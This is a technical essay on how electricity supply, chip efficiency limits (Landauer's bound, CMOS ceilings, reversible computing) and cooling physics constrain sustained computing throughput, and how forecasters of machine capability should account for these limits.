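# Power and cooling limits on sustained computing, and their place in forecasts of machine capability

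## Peak speed, sustained speed and the power behind them

Hardware-based forecasts of machine capability use the speed of computers to predict when machines will match human abilities. They extend a past trend in operations per second until it reaches an estimate for the human brain, and predict that machines will match humans at that date. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites classic forecasts of this kind by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men acknowledged the obvious objection that a fast computer also needs the right software. In Carlsmith's version of the objection for machine learning, a developer needs enough hardware to train a system as well as to run it, and training means running it a great many times.

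Hardware can compute only while it receives electricity and sheds heat, so a working machine's speed can be lower than the speed on its data sheet. For the same reason, computing speed can keep rising only if the power supply, or the amount of computation done per unit of power, also keeps growing.

Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a narrow measure, as Carlsmith points out, because computers also need memory and a way to move data in and out of it.

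### Where the electricity goes

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). According to *ETCInfer* (2026), a paper on scheduling and cooling in AI data centres, GPUs turn nearly all the electrical power they draw into heat. Energy is conserved, and a chip does no mechanical work, stores almost no energy and sends out very little in its signals, so the rest must become heat.

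Most of that heat comes from switching. Each tiny circuit on the chip behaves like a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. It fills when a signal goes from 0 to 1 and empties when the signal goes back. One full cycle draws energy equal to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Half of that energy turns to heat during charging and the other half during discharging. Multiplying by the number of cycles per second gives the dynamic power:

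dynamic power ≈ A × C × V² × f

Here C is the total capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and A is the share of the circuits that switch in an average cycle.

A faster clock needs a higher voltage to give correct results. *GreenLLM* (2025) treats voltage as roughly proportional to frequency, which makes power roughly proportional to the cube of frequency. Under that approximation, slowing the clock by 10% cuts dynamic power by 27%, and the last few percent of speed require the most additional power. The real saving is usually smaller, because voltage can fall only so far and a chip leaks current even when it isn't switching. Even an idle chip draws power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded 72.5 watts from an idle NVIDIA H100, against a mean peak of 696 watts under a stress test.

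### How a chip stays within its limits

A power limit is the largest draw, in watts, that an accelerator may reach. The manufacturer's rated maximum is called thermal design power (TDP), and an operator can set a lower limit. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains that a limit constrains a GPU only when the draw would otherwise exceed it; on lighter work, the clock stays at its default.

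*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) describes how GPUs' automatic controllers raise the clock as high as power and temperature permit. Throttling is the automatic lowering of the clock when a chip becomes too hot or draws too much power. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, a reference page for programmers, lists the triggers. A software power cap lowers the clock just far enough to keep the power draw within the limit, and software thermal slowdown lowers it far enough to keep the processor and its memory below their maximum operating temperatures. Hardware slowdown cuts the core clock by a factor of two or more when the temperature or power draw is too high, or when the system's power supply triggers an external brake.

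Thermal throttling works as a feedback loop. If a chip produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, its temperature rises until the controller lowers voltage and frequency. This reduces the chip's power, and it settles at a speed at which the cooling removes heat as fast as the chip produces it. Better cooling therefore lets a throttled chip perform more operations per second. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) observed such throttling in the training of large language models, where uneven temperatures across GPUs slowed some of their clocks. Performance models still tend to assume a fixed frequency, which Scrbak criticised in a talk on power management.

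### Power is a rate, energy is a total

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in joules. One watt is one joule per second, so an accelerator that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 2.52 million joules, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours. A site's grid connection limits how much power it can draw at any moment, while its electricity bill depends mostly on how much energy it uses.

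Reducing a cluster's power can increase the energy a job uses. Suppose a slower clock cuts power by 20% but makes the job take 30% longer. The job then uses 4% more energy (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way this happens. When one phase of a job slows down, the GPUs assigned to other phases draw power while they wait. The paper therefore counts the energy of every GPU assigned to a job, busy or idle.

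Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so this efficiency also equals FLOP/s per watt. Forecasters can therefore use it to convert a forecast of electricity supply into a forecast of computing speed.

### From the data sheet to delivered work

Peak throughput is the number of operations per second that a processor's data sheet lists for a given number format. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. For 16-bit numbers, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 312 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for NVIDIA's A100 and 989.4 trillion for its successor, the H100.

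These peak speeds are calculated. AMD's product page *Supercharging AI and HPC* derives the peak speed of the MI325X accelerator from its top "boost" clock of 2,100 MHz. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, the documentation for a performance-measuring tool, warns that the highest clock may not be realistic for every workload.

Processors usually fall short of their advertised peak speed even in tests designed to favor them. *Democratizing AI* (2025) compared the advertised peak with the best sustained rate for multiplying large matrices, the main operation in AI training, on the processors of three supercomputers. The best rate was 90% of peak on Perlmutter and 65% on Frontier; for Alps, the paper relied on an NVIDIA benchmark guide, which gave 82%. The gap is wide enough that AMD now publishes intermediate figures. In *Posts by Ben Sander*, on the company's engineering blog, Sander distinguishes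 between peak FLOPs, "max-achievable" FLOPs (the best sustained rate over a range of matrix sizes) and "typical attained" FLOPs (the rate over a representative set of sizes chosen before the test).

Sustained throughput, the speed a machine delivers on real work over days or months, is lower still. Utilisation is sustained throughput divided by peak throughput. AI developers usually report a related measure, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines MFU as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the peak FLOP/s of all the accelerators in the job. The numerator is calculated from the number of operations the model requires. Training requires about six operations per token (a word or fragment of a word) for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses), plus a smaller number for the part of the network that relates tokens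 to one another.

MFU varies considerably with the period over which it is measured. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, covers a training run of 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. MFU was 21% in steady running, measured against a data-sheet peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, and 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the job ran slowly for a while after each restart. Neither figure includes the time when no useful step was under way. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the 21.9 days, and the rest went on failures, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak over the whole period.

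The report's other totals allow a rough check. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 6,144 GPUs and 21.9 days, that is about 290 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 13% of peak. A forecaster who used the steady 21% as the long-run rate would overstate the work done by half or more.

### From watts to operations

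One identity connects a site's electricity to its computing:

R = (P / g) × F × U

R is sustained throughput in FLOP/s. P is the site's power in watts, and g is the all-in power per accelerator, or the site's power divided by its number of accelerators, so P / g is the number of accelerators the site can run. F is the peak throughput of one accelerator, and U is utilisation over the whole period, including lost time. The computation done in a period is R multiplied by the length of the period.

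*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre that Meta built for 150 megawatts, with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. To decide how many GPUs to install, Meta's planners divide the power budget by the total power needed per GPU, which includes the GPU's own power limit and its share of the power for the network and the other equipment in the rack. Dividing 150 megawatts by 83,000 gives about 1,800 watts per GPU, although the planners had set the limit for the GPU itself at 960 watts. A forecast that divided site power by the chip's rating alone would greatly overestimate how many chips the site could power.

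The power budget P and the power per accelerator g must cover the same equipment. Ardestani and colleagues use a power budget for computing equipment and treat the building's cooling plant as a separate constraint. If P instead covers the whole grid connection, g has to include each accelerator's share of the cooling power.

As an example of the identity with invented round numbers, a site with 100 megawatts that needs 2,000 watts per accelerator runs 50,000 of them. Each has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 5 × 10¹⁹. At 30% utilisation, R is 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses 240 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Counting all the power the site uses, that is 150 billion operations per joule.

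The four terms depend on one another. If an operator lowers the power limit, each accelerator slows down and U falls. But g also falls and more accelerators fit on the site, so R may go up or down.

### Counting a loss twice

Because the data-sheet peak assumes a high clock, utilisation measured against it already includes any loss from throttling. If a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s delivers 400 trillion on real work while throttled to 90% of its top clock, its utilisation is 40%. A forecaster who multiplies the peak by 40% and then takes off another 10% for heat counts the throttling twice and gets 360 trillion instead of 400 trillion.

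A separate deduction for the gap between advertised and achievable speed is right only when utilisation is measured against something other than the advertised peak. *Democratizing AI* reports its results against both the advertised peak and the best measured rate. One of Frontier's processors has an advertised peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP/s and a best measured rate of 125 trillion, so a program that ran at 100 trillion would score 52% against the first and 80% against the second. Only the 80% needs correcting before it can multiply a data-sheet peak. Cooling can also be deducted twice, if a forecaster includes it in g and then subtracts it from P as well. Lost time may not be deducted at all, because MFU often leaves it out, as in the Beam run, and the forecaster then has to include it.

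### Three ways a limit can enter a forecast

A physical limit can lower the starting level of a forecast, slow its growth or set a final maximum, and these changes have very different effects on the predicted date.

If a forecast starts from peak throughput and real machines sustain 30% of it, a one-off correction lowers the whole trend line by a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings. If speed doubles every year, the predicted date for reaching a given speed becomes 1.7 years later, however distant it was. The growth rate stays the same as long as utilisation does. A trend that already uses delivered speeds needs no correction.

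A limit on growth delays distant targets more than near ones. The identity P × (F × U / g) expresses throughput as site power, P, multiplied by energy efficiency, F × U / g. If each grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, throughput roughly doubles every year and increases a thousandfold in about ten years. If power stops growing but efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, throughput doubles roughly every two years, and the same increase takes about twenty.

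A ceiling is the maximum possible throughput, such as the product of the most power a site could obtain and the best efficiency that physics permits. If it is below the estimate for the brain, throughput will never reach that estimate. A ceiling far above the estimate may not affect the forecast date, which then depends more on whatever slows growth along the way. Evidence about power and heat, whether from physical theory, a laboratory test or a utility's plans, can change a forecast only through one or more of these routes, so its relevance depends on which routes it informs and by how much.

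## Physical theory: how little energy an operation can use

For a given power supply, a computer's top speed depends on how little energy each operation can use. Physics sets a minimum for ordinary computers because they erase information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument for this minimum in 1961.

### Landauer's limit

The basic laws of physics are reversible, which is central to Frank's account in *Back to the Future* (2018). Someone who knew the exact state of a closed system could in principle work out its state at any earlier time, so two different pasts can't lead to exactly the same present.

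Erasing a bit sets a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so two possible states of the cell become one. The laws of physics don't let two different states of an isolated system become the same state, so the difference must survive in the cell's surroundings, in the random motion of nearby atoms.

Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. After erasure its entropy is zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Adding entropy to surroundings at absolute temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to T times the entropy, which gives Landauer's limit:

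heat from erasing one bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit falls with temperature, but a colder computer needs a refrigerator. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips at −269°C using an estimated five times the limit. If that means the limit at −269°C, the bit releases about 1/72 as much heat as it would at five times the limit at 300 kelvin. But even with a perfect refrigerator, total energy use is about 72 joules for each joule of heat released at −269°C. This cancels the energy saving, and real refrigerators need more work than perfect ones.

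### What counts as an erasure

In Landauer's argument, erasure is any step that merges several possible states into fewer. Flipping a bit erases nothing, because the old value can be worked out from the new one. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so if the circuit discards the inputs, 00, 01 and 10 all become the same 0. In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues (2016) calculate the loss for two random inputs. The inputs carry 2 bits of information and the output carries 0.81, so each use loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

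The loss also depends on how often each input occurs. The same paper analyses an artificial synapse that receives a relevant signal in 1% of steps, and the signal differs from what the synapse already holds in only 1% of those. The synapse's minimum loss is 0.0006 kT per step. The familiar figure of kT ln 2 "per operation" is therefore a rule of thumb for logic gates with random inputs.

One floating-point operation involves many erasures, because an arithmetic circuit has many gates and each new calculation overwrites their previous outputs. A standard circuit for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. Each AND gate produces one bit and each adder produces two, so the circuit produces 40 bits. Erasing 40 random bits releases at least 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so one joule would allow at most about 9 × 10¹⁸ multiplications.

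Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. An NVIDIA H100 running at its data-sheet speed and full 700 watts uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the limit for one bit. Part of the gap exists because each operation involves many bits, but most of it is the energy that reliable transistors and wires need.

### From one bit to a working chip

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much of that gap engineers could close. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. The paper estimates the least energy that could plausibly be used to switch transistors and charge wires, and the least that could be lost to leakage. Its estimates are for 4-bit operations, because shorter numbers take less energy to process.

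An operation's switching energy is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but random thermal motion sometimes carries electrons over it. The chance that an electron can cross a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the transistor is useless as a switch. With a barrier of 30 kT, it is about one in ten trillion. Ho and colleagues therefore allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit.

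The estimate for the number of switches starts from the 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. In a typical circuit only about a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. The maximum of 3,000 includes an allowance for control circuits, based on the H100, which appears to use about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need.

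The cost of the wires follows from the capacitor formula in the previous section:

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²

Wire capacitance per metre has hardly changed in industry roadmaps since 2007, and Ho and colleagues allow for at most a tenfold improvement. They estimate an average wire length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, assuming that wires shrink along with transistors, and count one wire for each switch. They use a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor passes at most about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving.

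Leakage is current that flows through a transistor that is switched off. At an older figure of 10 nanoamps per transistor, the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts to leakage. Transistors with a raised fin of silicon, which chipmakers adopted in the 2010s, can leak tens of thousands of times less, which reduces the loss to about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their total. That estimate looks optimistic compared with the 72.5 watts that an idle H100 draws, although the idle figure also covers memory and other circuits that stay on.

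The estimate combines the two remaining costs, transistors and wires, by repeatedly drawing random values from every range. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. At the middle of each range, transistors and wires use almost the same energy, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each, so a breakthrough in only one of them would at best double the maximum number of operations per joule.

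To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the ceiling for 16-bit work is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², about 200 times less. Ho and colleagues summarize the room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. This range covers about one standard deviation either side of the mean, so values outside it are quite possible.

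Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, are much more pessimistic, putting conventional CMOS only about a factor of ten from its limit. They consider only the energy of a single logic signal, while Ho and colleagues also count savings from design, such as using fewer transistors per operation. Frank and Edwards use an industry roadmap in which signal energy halves by 2037, and they expect perhaps another factor-of-four reduction before thermal noise causes errors.

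Frank and Edwards compare the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022 and find that energy efficiency rose about 42,000-fold, with transistors and system design each contributing a factor of about 200. Ho and colleagues estimate that a further 200-fold gain is possible. If transistors can supply only a factor of eight or ten, design has to supply the remaining factor of 20 or so, which is the most doubtful part of the estimate.

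### How far accelerators have moved since 2023

NVIDIA's newest accelerator, Rubin, reached full production in 2026. NVIDIA lists the chip's peak speed as 4,000 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 17,500 trillion for 8-bit and 35,000 trillion for 4-bit. It also advertises 50,000 trillion for 4-bit, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many zeros. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The operations per joule in the table are speed divided by power, and the higher figure for Rubin assumes the chip keeps its full speed at 1,800 watts.

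| Number format | H100, per joule | Rubin, per joule | Estimated ceiling, per joule | Ceiling divided by Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130–170 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120–150 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240–310 |

(The H100's 8-bit entry is half of the speed that Frank and Edwards list, divided by 700 watts, because their speed also assumes that the chip skips zeros.)

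In the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, energy efficiency rose 1.2- to 1.6-fold on 16-bit numbers and 2.7- to 3.4-fold on 8-bit numbers, the latter a doubling every two to three years. A forecaster who compared the H100's 16-bit figure with Rubin's 4-bit figure would find an 11- to 14-fold gain. Chu and colleagues explain that the gains differ because NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit numbers, as it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats. That move can't go on for long, since few formats remain below four bits.

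At 4-bit precision, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell, but does only 1.5 to 2.7 times as many operations per joule. Chu and colleagues give Blackwell's speed as 10,000 trillion FLOP/s and its power as 1,000 to 1,400 watts.

The transistors themselves are improving more slowly. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's new manufacturing process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one IBM announced in 2021. A 70% gain over five years is equivalent to a doubling every six or seven years. IBM expects products that use the new process in as little as five years.

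All these figures are for chips at peak speed. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU when all the site's power is counted. This gives a peak of 1.4 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule. Real workloads reduce this further, in proportion to utilisation.

### When efficiency would reach the ceiling

Rubin's efficiency on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers is roughly 1/150 of the central estimate of the ceiling, so it would have to double about 7.2 times to reach it. Past rates of improvement suggest how long that might take. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU efficiency about every 2.7 years, in line with the later part of the trend known as Koomey's law. Between the two supercomputers that Frank and Edwards compare, efficiency grew 53% a year, or doubled every 1.6 years.

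| Distance to the ceiling | Doubling every 2.7 years | Doubling every 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 13 years | 8 years |
| 150 times | 20 years | 12 years |
| 750 times | 26 years | 15 years |

The rows for 30 and 750 are the central estimate divided and multiplied by five, about one standard deviation either way. The times assume that growth continues at full speed until it stops. Gains would more likely shrink as the ceiling came closer, so a forecast that extends the old rate for the whole period is too optimistic well before its last year.

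Forecasters can ignore this ceiling if their target needs only two or three more doublings of efficiency, but if it needs ten more, they should not assume that CMOS will deliver them. Theory is of little use for predicting next year's throughput. The 16-bit and 8-bit gains since the H100 differ by a factor of two because of one company's design choice, which no thermodynamic calculation could have predicted.

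The ceiling limits operations per joule, so a developer can still perform more operations by buying more electricity. Ho and colleagues consider an extreme case, far beyond what electricity supply would allow, in which one training run uses as much energy as the whole world did in 2021. Chips at the 16-bit ceiling could then perform about 10³⁵ operations in a year, roughly ten billion times the computation that went into GPT-4.

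The ceiling does limit how many operations a given budget can buy. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for at most about 10²² sixteen-bit operations, even if the chips were free. This limit hardly mattered in 2023, when, by Ho and colleagues' estimates, an H100 cost $30,000 and its electricity for five years cost about $3,000.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that merge states, and a computer can in principle avoid them. Landauer saw that a machine could keep information it no longer needed, but he thought this only postponed erasing it until the memory filled up. His colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the memory without erasing anything. The machine computes its answer, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working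 memory to its original state. Frank argues that this is the only way to keep improving the efficiency of general computing indefinitely, and that no known law of physics sets a minimum energy for it.

In electronics, the main saving comes from charging circuits slowly. With a fixed supply voltage, the half of CV² lost in charging a capacitor stays the same however slow or fast the circuit is. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is:

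energy lost ≈ (RC / t) × CV²

R is the resistance of the path. With t equal to 100 times RC, the loss is 1% of CV², and the supply recovers the remaining charge when the voltage falls again. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, explains why adiabatic switching also needs reversible logic. The circuit can return charge to the supply only while it still holds the information that determines which path the charge should take. If a gate erases that information, it loses the full CV², about a million times Landauer's limit. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips approach kT ln 2.

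Thornton also describes the drawbacks of adiabatic circuits. Halving the energy of an operation roughly doubles its duration. Most designs carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. The steadily rising and falling power supply needs its own generator, whose losses can cancel the energy saved. Adiabatic circuits also charge every node in every cycle, whether or not its value changes. If only a tenth of the nodes in a conventional circuit change per cycle, an adiabatic version with the same capacitance and voltage has to recover 90% of its energy to break even.

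Running an operation more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak for as long as the operation lasts. An operation uses the least energy at the speed where leakage and charging losses are equal. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) lists ways to reduce leakage, such as thicker insulation and lower temperatures.

Frank and Edwards used simple models of present and future transistors to estimate how much more efficient adiabatic circuits could be than conventional ones. Their preliminary result is that they could be up to about 400 times as efficient, but the largest gains occur when each chip uses very little power. At standard voltages, they found a 21-fold gain at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, while an H100 runs at about 86.

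An adiabatic circuit's power falls with the square of its speed. Ten chips that each run at a tenth of the original speed do the same work as one chip at full speed. Each uses a hundredth of the power, so together they use a tenth, but they require ten times as much silicon. At Ho and colleagues' prices for 2023, a buyer would spend another $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 of electricity. The trade would make more sense if chips were cheaper, or if the buyer had money but could get no more power. Frank and Edwards propose stacking many layers of circuits in one package, which would save space but would not reduce the cost of making the circuits.

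### What engineers have built

Researchers at MIT built reversible processors in the 1990s, but Frank recalls that conventional chips were improving too fast for funders to take much interest. The savings in early adiabatic circuits were modest. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites measurements showing about a fivefold reduction in energy, and simulations of another design showing about a tenfold reduction. Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit, though they need refrigeration. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost only 24 kT per switching element.

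The most advanced attempt with ordinary transistors comes from Vaire, a London company that says Frank is now one of its senior scientists. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire expected its components to halve the electricity that many computations need, though nobody had yet independently verified this. In August the company tested a chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* gives its energy saving as around 30% compared with a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank described it as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board energy-recycling power supply.

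Ice River is far simpler than an accelerator. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told eeNews Europe that the company's first chip had only basic, unoptimised logic, because the engineers had concentrated on the resonator, the part that recycles the energy. The resonator's size is another obstacle. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an AI accelerator, rejected Vaire's approach because a resonator can be 34 micrometres across, which is enough room for about 90,000 transistors at the H100's density.

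DeBenedictis, who used to work with Frank at Sandia, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream because the circuits are slow and packing in more of them raises the cost. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. A 30% energy saving equals about half a doubling of efficiency, a gain GPUs have usually made in less than a year and a half.

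## Physical theory: how heat leaves a chip, a rack and a building

A chip's heat must leave the building, and heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones. On its way out it passes through silicon, metal, liquid and air, and each step needs a temperature difference. The sum of those differences determines how hot the chip gets.

### From the chip to the coolant

Engineers call the temperature of a chip's transistors the junction temperature. In steady operation:

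junction temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is the temperature rise per watt of heat flowing along a path. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) adds up the temperature drops across the chip's package, the cold plate (a metal block with coolant running through it) and the rest of the cooling loop.

Suppose a chip's junction must not exceed 90°C and its coolant arrives at 45°C. A chip that draws 2,300 watts, the higher of Rubin's two default settings, then needs a thermal resistance of at most 0.02 degrees per watt. If the resistance were twice as high, the chip would throttle at half that power unless the operator supplied coolant at 0°C.

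Thermal resistance depends on area, because the same heat passes more easily through a large surface than a small one. Engineers therefore also track heat flux, the power per square centimetre. A 2,000-watt kitchen hotplate 18 centimetres across gives off about 8 watts per square centimetre, less than a tenth of the H100's 86.

Some of the temperature rise happens inside the transistors, where no coolant can reach. *ETCInfer* cites a comparison in which 7-nanometre transistors heated themselves by 12 degrees, which slowed their switching by up to 25%. The 5-nanometre transistors heated themselves by 17 degrees and slowed by up to 39%.

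Stacking chips shortens the wires between them, which saves energy, but it makes heat harder to remove. Take a stack of N identical layers that each produce P watts, with coolant only on top. Let R be the thermal resistance from the top layer to the coolant, and r the resistance between neighbouring layers. All the heat has to leave through the top, and heat from the bottom layer has to cross every layer above it, so:

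temperature rise of the bottom layer = N × P × R + P × r × N(N − 1)/2

Going from one layer to four quadruples the first term and adds 6 × P × r. Even if r were zero, four layers together could produce no more heat than one layer alone. Frank and Edwards' proposal to stack many layers of adiabatic circuits avoids this problem only because each layer would use very little power.

### From the rack to the pipes

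A coolant carries heat away by warming up:

heat carried per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree, about 4,190 joules for water and 1,005 for air. Carrying away 100 kilowatts of heat takes 2.4 litres (2.4 kilograms) of water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees, or 5,500 litres (6.6 kilograms) of air per second if the air warms by 15 degrees.

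Racks now use enough power to make this difference decisive. NVIDIA says data centres once ran at 20 kilowatts per rack and today's largest can support more than 135. For the newest racks, which hold 72 Rubin GPUs, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kilowatts. The table gives the formula's results for all three power levels, using the same temperature rises as above. The last column assumes that air enters through the whole front of a rack 0.6 metres wide and 2 metres high.

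| Rack power | Water needed | Air needed | Air speed at the rack's front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 0.5 kg/s | 1.1 m³/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 135 kW | 3.2 kg/s | 7.5 m³/s | 6 m/s |
| 227 kW | 5.4 kg/s | 12.5 m³/s | 10 m/s |

At 227 kilowatts, air would have to blow through the servers at almost 40 kilometres an hour. Moving that air would also take a lot of power. The power a fan or pump draws equals the pressure drop times the volume flow, divided by its efficiency. For a 100-kilowatt rack, with plausible pressure drops of 400 pascals for air and 100,000 for water and an efficiency of 50%, the fans would draw 4.4 kilowatts and the pump about 0.5. Doubling the flow roughly quadruples the pressure drop, so it takes about eight times the power.

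In direct-to-chip cooling, now the usual method for AI racks, coolant runs through cold plates on the processors. Earlier liquid-cooled servers cooled only their main processors this way and used air for everything else. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the Rubin generation cools every component with liquid and has no fans. The coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, the same 10-degree rise as in the table. Richard Whitmore, who runs the cooling company Motivair, says in the same post that liquid became "mandatory" once power per chip passed a certain level.

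Immersion cooling puts whole servers in a bath of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. This cools every component without separate plates and pipes. However, for the same temperature rise, the oils operators use absorb about half as much heat per kilogram as water, and their thermal conductivity is several times lower, so a hot processor needs a larger temperature difference between itself and the coolant than it would under a good cold plate. Some baths use a fluid that boils on the chip. Boiling a kilogram of a typical fluorocarbon absorbs about 100 kilojoules, while warming a kilogram of water by 10°C absorbs 42, so less fluid has to circulate. Turyshev notes that boiling systems are generally more complex and make faults harder to manage.

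A third method cuts narrow channels into the silicon itself, which removes most of the layers between transistor and coolant. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford University tested such a chip at 790 watts per square centimetre, nine times the H100's heat flux, and it ran at most 71 degrees hotter than the incoming water. Channels between the layers of a stack would also remove most of the penalty for stacking, because each layer would have its own coolant. Such chips are hard to manufacture because the channels take up space that vertical wires need. The channels can also clog, and a leak can ruin an expensive chip.

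Cold plates are cheap compared with the chips they cool. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates for the liquid-cooling parts of one rack, which are $49,860 for the Blackwell Ultra generation and $55,710 for Vera Rubin. Even at the 2023 H100 price of $30,000 each, 72 accelerators would cost $2.2 million, so the cooling parts would add less than 3%.

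A rack's cooling requirement is a poor guide to how many accelerators a site can run. Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks, or 4,340 watts per GPU. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site, described in the previous section, allots 2,500 watts per GPU. Supermicro presumably sizes its equipment for the most that a rack might draw, and its 5 megawatts may also cover storage and other servers. A forecaster who chose the wrong figure for total power per accelerator would misjudge the number of accelerators by a factor of 1.7.

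### From the building to the outdoors

The building's cooling plant takes heat from the racks' coolant and releases it outdoors. If the coolant is hot enough, it can flow through a dry cooler, a large outdoor radiator with fans. If the servers need coolant colder than the outdoor air, the operator has to use a chiller, a refrigerator that moves heat from cold to hot. The second law of thermodynamics sets the least work a chiller can do:

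work per joule of heat ≥ (T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold

To cool water to 7°C and release the heat at 40°C, a perfect chiller uses 0.118 joules of electricity per joule of heat, and a real one perhaps twice that. Cooling the water only to 8°C reduces the perfect chiller's electricity use by 3.4%. This is close to the industry estimate, cited by NVIDIA, that each degree saves about 4% of cooling energy costs. *ETCInfer* cites a study in which raising the air temperature from the usual 20–25°C to about 41°C cut cooling energy costs by up to 56%. Compounding 4% per degree over that rise gives an expected saving of 48% to 58%.

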